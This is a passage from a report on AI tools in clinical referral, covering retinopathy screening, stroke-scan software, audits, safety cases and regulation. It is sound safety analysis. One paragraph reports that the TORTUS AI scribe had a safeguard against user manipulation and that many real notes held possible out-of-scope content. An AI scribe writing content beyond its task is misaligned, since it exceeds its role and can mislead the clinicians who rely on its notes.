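A second study of the Thai programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, could identify cases the software missed because regional specialists also reviewed every image. It covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, including those with unreadable photographs or poor eyesight. The specialists' review protected patients as well as measuring the software's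 accuracy. Without it, a programme using the same software could expect to miss about nine in every 100 people with sight-threatening disease and would have no way to identify them.

*Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful later report. It describes one community hospital where AI and trained staff graded photographs in alternate weeks for 32 weeks. The AI screened 645 people and cleared 444. A retinal specialist at the referral centre reviewed the photographs remotely and judged that five of the 444 (1.1%) should have been referred. Those five were 3.7% of the 134 people in whom the specialist saw sight-threatening disease, and only this second percentage can be compared with a sensitivity.

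The AI flagged 201 people, and the specialist agreed about 129. Of those, 115 (89.1%) attended their referral. The hospital had no system failures.

This appears to be the Thai study in the review of attendance described earlier, which gave two figures for attendance without AI. In the weeks without AI, staff flagged 175 people. They referred 11 directly, of whom eight attended, and booked the other 164 with a visiting ophthalmologist, who examined 116 and referred 11 of them onward. Nine of those 11 attended. Attendance was 70.9% (124 of 175) counting everyone who reached the next appointment, and 77.3% (17 of 22) counting only formal referrals. A hospital's attendance rate can therefore change by several percentage points depending on what it counts as a referral.

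In February 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy* announced a plan to expand screening in Thailand, with about a million free screenings over ten years. That averages 100,000 a year in a country where 6 million people have diabetes. The number of screenings measures activity, and a programme could reach a million without getting any more people to treatment.

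Veeva's *Expansion of integrated AI solution for diabetic retinopathy screening in Thailand*, a trial registry entry, describes a comparison of AI and manual screening with 34,500 participants. The trial should give a much firmer estimate of missed disease, but it excludes people whose eyes staff can't photograph. Rahmati and colleagues found the same gap in their review of attendance, where the studies lacked data on unreadable images, so the reviewers couldn't tell how many patients had dropped out at that point.

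### A regional programme in southern India

The software has been used much more widely in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports that the programme has screened more than 600,000 people, some of them in remote areas without an ophthalmologist. The researchers checked its performance again at that point because accuracy can change when staff photograph eyes differently, a camera goes out of adjustment or the mix of patients shifts.

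If 5% of 600,000 people have referable disease, a one-percentage-point change in sensitivity changes the number of cases detected by 300. The programme's average sensitivity can hide a problem at one clinic. Suppose 45 sites screen equal numbers of patients with a sensitivity of 95%, and a faulty camera cuts it to 50% at one of them. Overall sensitivity falls only to 94%, which looks like chance variation, while the affected clinic misses half of its cases. A programme therefore needs to check each site separately, starting with simple signs such as a sudden change in the share of photographs the software rejects.

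The Indian software could not grade about a fifth of images, a share similar to that in the early Thai clinics. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*, a three-week study in Nantong, China, had a lower failure rate. It excluded 3.0% of eyes for poor image quality, but that figure omits 99 of the 1,847 patients, who did not complete the photographs. Including them, about 8% of eyes had no usable result. A short study with a research team on hand is also weak evidence of how the same equipment would perform after several years in a county clinic.

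### Why patients do not complete referrals

Patients can also drop out after a clear result. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports on people aged 60 and over in Punjab, northern India, who had AI screening at home or at a community health centre. Screening took place in the spring and early summer of 2021 and 2022, during the pandemic. Of 390 people, 159 received a report advising them to go to the district hospital. A month later, only 23 of them (14.5%) had seen anyone about their eyes.

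Only nine of the 23 went to the district hospital, and the others went elsewhere. If the programme had relied on that hospital's register, it would have concluded that about 6% had attended. The phone calls gave a better figure, but it is still uncertain because the researchers could not reach 31 people and counted them all as non-attenders. If all 31 had gone, attendance would have been 34%.

The reasons people gave for not attending had little to do with the software. Of the 105 whose reasons were recorded, 21 had no family member to help them, 17 believed their eyes were fine, 14 were busy with the harvest and nine had other health problems. Four mentioned the cost of treatment and two the distance.

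Patients and health workers mentioned cost and transport much more often in 28 longer interviews. The most likely explanation is that people who never set out for the hospital had not yet faced the bills. One patient who did go was then referred to another hospital for eye injections, but could not afford them because of the distance. Interviewees also described long queues at the tertiary hospital, and patients who put their failing sight down to age or thought they needed new glasses.

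Chauhan and colleagues found no clear difference in age, income or education between those who attended and those who didn't, but with only 23 attenders they could have missed a large difference. The pandemic probably lowered attendance too, so 14.5% is a poor forecast for an ordinary year. The reasons for not attending are more useful than the rate, because a programme can move its screening days to avoid the harvest and ask at the screening who will accompany the patient to hospital. Attendance was higher in the Rwandan and Tanzanian trials, but many patients who received a prompt result still did not attend.

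### Stroke scans and faster transfer

The largest observational study of AI and referral covers stroke patients in ordinary hospitals, one level above community clinics. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, a specialist can remove it through a tube threaded into the artery. This treatment, thrombectomy, works best early, and only specialist centres offer it. In England, nearly three-quarters of stroke patients first go to a nearer hospital, which often has nobody on site with the expertise to read the brain scan. AI can read the scan and help staff decide whom to transfer.

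*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) used national records of 452,952 stroke patients at 107 hospitals from 2019 to 2023. Twenty-six of the hospitals installed Brainomix 360 Stroke software for the evaluation. The thrombectomy rate at these 26 hospitals doubled from 2.3% to 4.6% of patients. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) repeats this figure.

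But the thrombectomy rate also rose at the other 81 hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%. If the rate at the 26 hospitals had risen in the same proportion, it would have reached about 3.7% without the AI. That leaves about 0.9 percentage points that could be due to the AI, or nine extra thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients instead of 23.

Even this smaller figure could be too low or too high. By the end of the study, 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals were also using stroke AI, up from five at the start, so it may understate the AI's effect. But the 26 hospitals belonged to networks that had joined an evaluation of thrombectomy care. They may also have improved their ambulance transfers or staffing during the study, which would make the AI's effect look larger than it was.

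Staff at the 26 hospitals recorded whether they had used AI for each patient, and they had used it for 53.6%. Of these patients, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. After adjustment for age, stroke severity, time of arrival and other factors, the odds of thrombectomy were 1.57 times as high with AI (confidence interval 1.33 to 1.86). This comparison has the same weakness as the one that made the AI stethoscope look so effective. A doctor who already suspects a large clot has more reason to open the AI's reading, and adjustment can't account for suspicions that doctors didn't record.

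Several of the researchers, including the corresponding author, work for Brainomix. The NHS paid for the study, and people independent of the company analysed the data. The software probably helped more patients get a thrombectomy, but the study cannot establish how many more. A cleaner comparison in England is now unlikely because every stroke centre in the country received AI software in summer 2024, more than a year before the results came out.

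Three studies have also measured whether AI saves time:

| Place | Patients counted | Time measured | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Transferred from a local hospital | Arrival at the first hospital to departure | 64 minutes shorter |
| Catalonia, Spain | 265 transferred from two local hospitals | Arrival to request for transfer | No clear change (from 6 minutes shorter to 4 longer) |
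| Western Sweden | 970 who had a thrombectomy | First scan to start of treatment | 12 minutes shorter |

The Swedish figure comes from *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, which compares periods before and after the software was introduced, so other changes in those years could have contributed to it.

*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) studied software in Catalonia that can spot a clot on a plain scan. The share of patients who had a second scan, with injected dye, at the local hospital rose from 28% to 81%, although the researchers had hoped the software would spare patients this scan. Fewer patients then needed another scan at the specialist centre, and treatment began about 31 minutes sooner after arrival at the local hospital. Patients were no less disabled three months later. The earlier dye scans, which a hospital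 could order without any AI, are the most likely reason for the faster treatment, so it would be easy to credit the software wrongly. Neurologists on a video link were already deciding whether to transfer patients within about an hour, so there may have been little room to speed up that decision.

All three time measures exclude patients who stayed at the local hospital, so none of these averages gets worse if the software overlooks a clot and the patient stays. The Catalan researchers had planned to measure the software's accuracy, but dropped the usual measures because many of the patients who stayed never had a definitive diagnosis.

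### How staff keep remote triage safe

Staff often correct an AI system's mistakes without recording them. Gyberg and colleagues interviewed ten people at a Swedish digital clinic that handles about 50,000 consultations a year. Patients there answer automated questions and then book a short video call, in which a clinician decides whether they have come to the right place.

The staff did not rely on the automated answers. One system asked patients whether they thought they had Alzheimer's disease. Patients could not go back and correct a reply, and the summary did not clearly separate the patient's words from the software's. Clinicians therefore read the patient's earlier records, asked the questions again in their own words and watched how the patient responded. They sent people who needed a physical examination to an ordinary clinic. The software's suggested diagnoses sometimes reminded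 clinicians of something they had overlooked, so they did not ignore them altogether.

Some of the dangers had little to do with the advice. Poor audio could obscure what a patient said, and patients whose calls failed sometimes left and had to start again. Staff filed incident reports about technical faults and raised them with the developers. Ordinary clinics, when busy, sent people to the online service without checking whether they needed to be examined in person, and the service's staff then had to send them back. After an earlier AI system was no longer in use, the booking forms sent most patients to doctors instead of nurses, and managers had to ask doctors to work extra shifts.

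These interviews describe the work well but are a poor basis for estimating risk, because the clinic's manager suggested whom to interview and staff can describe only the errors they noticed. The staff's skill also hides the software's faults. If a clinician asks everything again and reaches the right decision, nobody is harmed and the bad questionnaire may never appear in an incident report. Another clinic could then buy the software because of its clean record and use it without the video call.

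### Three errors and the checks that apply

At the Thai community hospital, staff took and uploaded photographs of five patients' eyes, and the AI found nothing that required a referral. In most programmes, the patients would have gone home until their next screening. Here, a specialist at the referral centre also read the photographs and saw signs of sight-threatening disease. This second reading could not have caught disease that the photographs did not show.

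In Catalonia, local hospitals' scans were supposed to go automatically to the software company's cloud, and the AI's reading to come back through Microsoft Teams. This process failed in 10 of the 141 transfers (7%). Five patients' scans never reached the software, and it failed to process the plain scans of another five. These patients still reached the specialist centre because the neurologist had examined them by video and could decide to transfer them without the AI's result. If the hospital had treated a missing result as an all-clear, as some clinicians seem to have done in the experiment with deferred predictions, the same fault could have prevented the transfer of a patient with a blocked artery.

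The third error occurred in the depression program with 14 patients. The program compared patients' scores on symptom questionnaires to guide treatment under a Canadian guideline, but the comparison was faulty and a link between two pages of the guideline was broken. The team corrected the software during the trial and reported no serious harm. However, an error of this type could make a worsening patient look stable and lead the doctor to delay referral to a psychiatrist. The developers should have caught it before the first visit by entering invented patients with known scores and following every branch of the guideline.

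### Why missed referrals seldom become incident reports

Databases of AI incidents contain thousands of reports and hazards from the past decade, according to Naye and colleagues. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, probably most of all for missed referrals.

Suppose the software had cleared Mrs Banda. The clinic records a normal result and tells her to come back next year. Eight months later she loses part of her sight and goes straight to the tertiary hospital, where an ophthalmologist finds advanced retinopathy and treats it. The doctor has no particular reason to ask about a photograph from a village clinic. If Mrs Banda mentions it, the doctor would need to obtain the picture, decide whether the new vessels were already visible and find out that software had graded it, and somebody would then have to write a report. The nurse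 who took the photograph hears nothing, and the result still looks correct in the clinic's register.

Each of these steps loses cases. Suppose the software misses 100 people, and 60 of them later reach a hospital that diagnoses the disease. If doctors ask about earlier screening in half of those 60 cases, obtain the photograph in half of the cases they ask about, and report one in five of the errors they find, the database receives three reports. These proportions are invented, but even generous ones would leave most misses unreported. Requiring staff to report incidents does not capture the misses that nobody notices.

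An unnecessary referral is much easier to detect than a missed one, because the hospital examines the healthy patient within weeks and knows who sent them. Crashes, rejected photographs and lost connections are visible at once. Incident reports will therefore tend to overstate a system's inconvenience and understate its danger. The number of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients the system assessed and how willing staff are to report. A clinic that files ten reports a year may be paying more attention than one that files none. The Nigerian health workers rarely reported AI errors, even though most later said there had been some.

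To find missed referrals, a clinic could give the nearest hospitals a yearly list of the patients its software had cleared and ask which of them had since been diagnosed with the disease. This would cost little where both keep electronic records with the same patient number. The check would find Mrs Banda, but not a neighbour who is losing her sight at home, or one who went to a different hospital, as most of the attenders in Punjab did. For those patients, the clinic still needs a specialist to re-read a sample of the cleared photographs, and a way to call people back when the specialist disagrees with the software.

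## Safety cases, regulation and monitoring

Re-reading cleared photographs is one of several safeguards a clinic needs, and somebody has to judge whether the safeguards together are good enough. A safety case sets out that judgement as a claim about safety, the evidence for it (test results, audits and records) and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, accuracy measured at a tertiary hospital is evidence, but a safety case for a village clinic would also have to argue that the system should be as accurate there.

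NHS suppliers also keep a hazard log. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the log must track each hazard from discovery, through risk assessment and reduction, to later monitoring.

### A safety case for one hazard

One hazard is that a clinic tells a patient with referable disease that she needs no referral. A possible claim about this hazard is that "in these clinics, with this camera and this software version, staff tell no more than 5% of people with referable disease that they need no referral." The 5% is invented, and a real programme would have to justify its limit, for instance by comparing it with what human graders miss.

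The table uses the earlier worked example, in which 500 of 10,000 people have referable disease and the software misses 50 of them.

| Cause | Safeguard | Evidence so far | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph doesn't show the disease | An unreadable eye means another photograph or a referral | In London, one product flagged 96% of unreadable visits and another 36% | Unknown until the clinic tests its own product |
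| The software misses disease in a clear photograph | A nurse reads every photograph before seeing the software's result | Software sensitivity of 84–94% in Tanzania; no local figure for the nurse | 10 people if she judges independently, 40 if she defers |
| Staff treat a missing result as an all-clear | The screen shows "not checked", and staff can't close the visit | Clinicians undertreated patients when an AI gave no prediction; nobody tested this wording | Unknown |
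| A result goes to the wrong patient | Staff match the name and date of birth | None yet | Unknown |
| The software flags disease, but a worker overrules it | A second person compares each day's flagged patients with the letters sent | Kenyan clinical officers often set aside sound advice; nobody tested the comparison | Probably small if someone does it daily |
| An update or new camera reduces accuracy | The programme tests the change first and audits afterwards | Different for each change | Lasts until an audit detects it |

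The claim allows 25 out of 500 people to be wrongly reassured. If the nurse judges independently, up to 15 of those cases can come from other causes. If she defers to the software, the claim fails, however good the other safeguards are. The clinic therefore needs evidence of whether she judges independently more than it needs another accuracy study. Among her ordinary cases, the clinic could include photographs of diseased eyes that the software had cleared and count how many she catches.

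The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, warns in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that staff may check less carefully as they come to trust a reliable system. It suggests review time as an indirect sign of this. A nurse who spent ten seconds on each photograph at launch but spends only two a year later has probably stopped looking properly.

The same report shows how evidence from artificial tests can mislead. The AI scribe TORTUS had a safeguard against users who tried to manipulate it into going beyond its job. The safeguard worked in simulated tests but made no significant difference in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the scribe. About 39% of real notes contained possible out-of-scope content without active safeguards, and about 20% did with them.

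This safety case leaves out the 218 people in the example who are correctly referred but don't attend, and patients like Mrs Banda whom a clinic might wrongly label as routine. Missed appointments and wrong labels need separate entries in the hazard log.

### Who answers for the whole chain

Suppose the software correctly flags Mrs Banda, but the clinic's letter-drafting tool leaves out the new vessels. The nurse signs the letter, and the district hospital books an appointment three months away. Two suppliers, a clinic and a hospital each controlled part of what happened.

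England has separate clinical-risk standards for manufacturers of health software and the organisations that use it. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0160 requires organisations using the software to assess the risks of their own deployment and confirm that the manufacturer complied with DCB0129, as NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains.

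Sources differ on the legal force of these standards. NHS England's guidance for developers describes them as legally required, but according to the review, health bodies must currently "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. The current versions date from 2018, and focus groups in the review found gaps on AI and on work between organisations. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

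In Mrs Banda's case, the clinic and the hospital would each assess their own software under DCB0160. The NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* makes the supplier and the "end user organisation" responsible for the clinical safety of systems that connect to its electronic referral service. A referral involves at least two such organisations, so each could have a sound safety case while nobody checks whether the letter still matches the photograph.

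The MHRA regulates medical devices and runs the AI Airlock, a programme that tests how the rules work on real products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, and the third began in October 2026. Taking part does not mean that a product is approved. The MHRA would regulate the retinal classifier, but probably not the letter tool. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports MHRA guidance that voice software is not a medical device if it is intended only to transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review.

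The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the MHRA, published its recommendations in September. It recommends that makers, health providers, professionals and regulators have distinct responsibilities, and that contracts between makers and providers record which risk controls each will maintain. The government has yet to respond. HSSIB, England's healthcare safety investigator, welcomed the recommendations in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), noting that AI safety is not the responsibility of any one organisation. Sharing responsibility is realistic, but it must still be somebody's job to notice when a patient's urgent referral has become a routine one. The software cannot hold that responsibility because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*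 notes.

In the United States, Congress exempted some decision support software from device regulation in 2016. Software that analyses a medical image or a sensor signal does not qualify, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so the retinal classifier and MedRLM's sensor trigger would be outside the exemption. To qualify, software must also let health professionals independently review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes this criterion and reports complaints that the FDA's 2022 guidance had added conditions not in the law. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it again on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Because the criteria are in the statute, the revisions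 could change only how the agency interprets them.

An LLM adviser that shows Mrs Phiri's nurse a recommendation and the guideline behind it could qualify for the exemption. The same adviser offered to Mrs Phiri herself would not, and one for community health workers might not either, if they don't count as health professionals. The review criterion requires only that the software be intended to make review possible, and the experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that a busy nurse will do the review. FDA policy covers software functions, and the device rules don't assign anyone to oversee the clinic, the letter and the hospital together. Duke-Margolis (2026) recommends that health systems define who is responsible for the risks of each AI tool throughout its use.

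The EU's AI Act will place extra duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring. AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body count as high-risk, and their makers will have to comply with both the Act and existing device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage.

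The same amendment narrows the Act's definition of a safety component to exclude functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. Taylor Wessing notes that the exclusion doesn't apply where a failure would endanger health. This exception matters for software that sorts a hospital's referral queue, which a supplier might describe as an efficiency tool, because a wrong sort can delay urgent treatment. The Act assigns duties to both the provider of a system and those who deploy it. Mrs Banda's case would involve two providers and two deployers, each responsible for its own part.

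The World Health Organization's guidance has no legal force of its own, but a health ministry without a large regulator may rely heavily on it. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) supports collective responsibility, in which everyone who developed and deployed a system answers for the harm it causes. This could help Mrs Banda obtain redress without proving which organisation failed, but it would not identify who should have caught the mistake in time to save her sight.

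None of these rules assigns responsibility for the whole chain, so a programme has to appoint an owner. The natural choice is the body that runs the screening, because it can write the contracts. The contracts should give it one shared hazard log, access to the hospital's diagnoses, and the power to suspend the software.

### Auditing the people the software clears

If a specialist re-reads the photographs of 300 randomly chosen people whom the software cleared and finds no referable disease, the programme can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cleared people have it. If 1% did have it, the chance of finding no cases among 300 people would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%.

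An audit of 300 cleared people that finds no misses is weaker reassurance than it sounds. In the worked example, 50 of the 8,600 cleared people were misses, a rate of 0.58%. At that rate, an audit of 300 would find about two misses on average, and none 17% of the time.

The miss rate among cleared people is also a poor guide to sensitivity. With 500 diseased people among the 10,000 screened and a specificity of 90%, a miss rate of 1% means about 86 missed cases, so sensitivity is only 83%. If 100 people had the disease, the software could miss 90 of them and still have a miss rate of 1%. A programme should therefore use the audit to estimate how many cases it missed in total, and compare that with the number it found. Some of the 300 should also have a full eye examination, in case their photographs don't show the disease.

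A single audit is also too small to reveal a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Four audits of 300 over a year would find about 7 misses at 90% sensitivity and 14 at 80%. If the programme investigated whenever the yearly total reached 12, it would raise a false alarm in about 5% of years and detect the drop about 73% of the time. Because this check takes a year, the programme also needs the quicker signs described earlier, such as a sudden change in the share of rejected photographs.

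If the software returns a score, the programme can find missed cases more efficiently by re-reading those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,600 cleared people fall in this group, and they include 35 of the 50 misses. Re-reading 300 of their cases would find about 10 people who need treatment, compared with about two in a random sample of 300. The programme still needs a random sample to estimate the overall miss rate, because the targeted sample would greatly overstate it.

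### Local thresholds and subgroups

Before launch, a programme can run the software in silent mode, have experts grade the same patients, and check how many cases each threshold would catch and how many false alarms it would raise. If 5% of patients have referable disease, the programme would need to examine about 2,000 people to find 100 cases. Even with 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 83% to 94%. The hospital should help choose the threshold because it has to see the referred patients, and the safety case should record how many missed cases the programme and the hospital agreed to accept, and why.

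Once the software is in use, the programme also needs limits that trigger action. MHRA points out that a change can be statistically detectable without mattering to patients. In a programme with hundreds of thousands of patients, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 89.5% might be detectable but hardly urgent. Three missed cases of advanced retinopathy at one small clinic should be investigated the same day, even if they are not statistically significant.

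Small groups of patients are harder to check. If only 60 of the 300 people in an audit are over 70 and the specialist finds no misses among them, the true miss rate in that group could still be almost 5%. To show that it is below 1%, the specialist would need to re-read photographs of 300 people over 70. No programme can do this for every combination of age, sex, skin colour and clinic, so programmes should start with groups in which there is a known reason to expect errors, such as people with cataracts for a retinal camera or people with dark skin for a pulse oximeter. They should also check that a fix for one group has not caused errors in others. Participants in the AI Airlock's work on a skin-cancer tool warned that retraining it for one group could make it worse for another.

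### Approving updates

The supplier of an LLM adviser could edit its prompt, replace the guidelines it searches, or switch to a new model from another company, all without changing the system's name or appearance. The contract should therefore forbid such changes without notice, and the clinic should record which version produced each recommendation.

A predetermined change control plan sets out in advance which changes a maker may make, what tests those changes must pass and how to return to the old version. The MHRA describes such a plan for an NHS tool that summarises patients' records at discharge. The plan covers changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. An update can go ahead only if it passes checks on the same measures that staff use to monitor the tool, such as its rate of invented statements. Draft UK regulations published in 2026 would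 formally recognise such plans, but only for products that an outside body assesses. They would not cover the lowest-risk class of devices, whose makers register them on their own declaration.

A clinic can test an update to a retinal classifier by running the old and new versions on the same stored photographs. Suppose 400 of these show referable disease, and the old version detects 360 and the new one 368, so sensitivity rises from 90% to 92%. The new version may still have missed 12 cases that the old one detected, if it also detected 20 that the old one missed. If most of those 12 come from one clinic or one age group, the programme should fix the problem before installing the update.

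The test set also needs photographs of diseased eyes that the old version missed, and the audits are the best source of these. If all the diseased eyes come from patients whom the hospital diagnosed after the old software referred them, the old version will find every one, and the new version can only match it or look worse.

### When to switch the system off

Before launch, a programme should write its rules for suspending the software, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. It could suspend the software at a single clinic if the camera there fails or the clinic's rejection rate suddenly changes. It should suspend the software everywhere if results reach the wrong patients, if an unapproved version goes live, or if the missed cases found in an audit reach the set limit. One named person should be able to suspend the software without waiting for a committee or the supplier's consent.

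Switching off the AI system also causes harm if the clinic has nothing to replace it. Sending all 10,000 people in the worked example to a hospital with 600 appointments would delay care for the urgent cases. A better fallback is to send the photographs to human graders, starting with those of people who have poor eyesight or previous retinopathy. If an update caused the fault, restoring the last approved version may be quicker.

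The programme must then find the people it has already cleared. If it clears 8,600 people in three months, a fault that lasts four weeks affects about 2,650 of them. Staff must re-read their photographs and call back anyone who needs treatment. They can do this only if the clinic kept the photographs, the software version that produced each result, and a working phone number for each person.

### How much evidence should come before use

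A programme can monitor a system in use only after exposing patients to it, and people disagree about how much the programme should know about the system before then.

The UK National Screening Committee takes the stricter view. Its criteria for screening programmes call for high-quality randomised trials showing a reduction in deaths or illness. The criteria are not specific to AI, but they apply to programmes that invite people who feel well and tell most of them that nothing is wrong. Borycki, Peute and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System*, want more rigorous testing, from the laboratory to real-life settings, but do not ask for trials with health outcomes. They point out that ordinary software testing misses errors that appear only under the pressure of real care. Their example is a chatbot that the NHS introduced in 2018, which missed symptoms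 and increased unnecessary use of emergency services.

There is a good case for demanding outcome trials. In Kenya, an AI adviser improved the notes without clearly improving patients' health, so encouraging early results can be a poor guide to benefit. A wide roll-out can also remove the chance to measure the benefit, as happened when every English stroke centre received AI software before the main study of it appeared. A clinic with no clinician is the least likely to have a specialist who can re-read 300 photographs every quarter, so a roll-out that is meant to be monitored may have no effective monitoring there. Patients wrongly cleared by the software may also ignore later symptoms because they believe their eyes are healthy.

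The National Commission favours earlier use under supervision. It proposes staged authorisations, in which a new model would work under tight restrictions until it had proved safe in practice. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares these authorisations to a learner driver's L-plates. The Commission's chair says more broadly that people do not try to live in "absolute safety" (Denniston, in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*). Many respondents to the Commission's call for evidence were nevertheless worried about the current rules, and 61% considered the requirements for clinical evidence insufficient.

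The Commission's proposals are for a health service that has doctors, and the case for early use is stronger where there are none. Borycki and colleagues cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for the view that AI can bring medical advice to people who can't afford to see a professional. OpenAI sells such a product, but that doesn't affect the argument. In the worked example, screening 10,000 people gets 220 of them to treatment. If a region with no other screening could screen 10,000 people a year but waited four years for a trial, about 880 people would go without treatment in the meantime. The software misses 50 people in every 10,000, but they would have had no diagnosis without it either.

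Much of the disagreement depends on what the AI would replace. If it would replace competent human graders, waiting does little harm and patients could end up worse off with the AI, so the two should be compared directly first. If it would replace nothing and the disease has a treatment known to work, as advanced retinopathy does, it is hard to justify waiting for a trial with blindness as its outcome. Good local accuracy results and a hospital with available appointments should be enough to start. An LLM adviser for every kind of complaint needs stronger evidence, because nobody has yet shown that following its advice makes patients healthier. WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) takes a similarly graduated approach, with randomised trials for the highest-risk tools and prospective testing in real use for others.

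A programme can often start early and still run a trial. Few health services can equip 60 clinics at once, so some clinics will have to wait anyway. If the service chooses the order at random, the clinics still waiting form a fair comparison group. Researchers can then count how many people in each group reach treatment and how many arrive at hospital with advanced disease. The service should also set aside money for audits before the first clinic starts.
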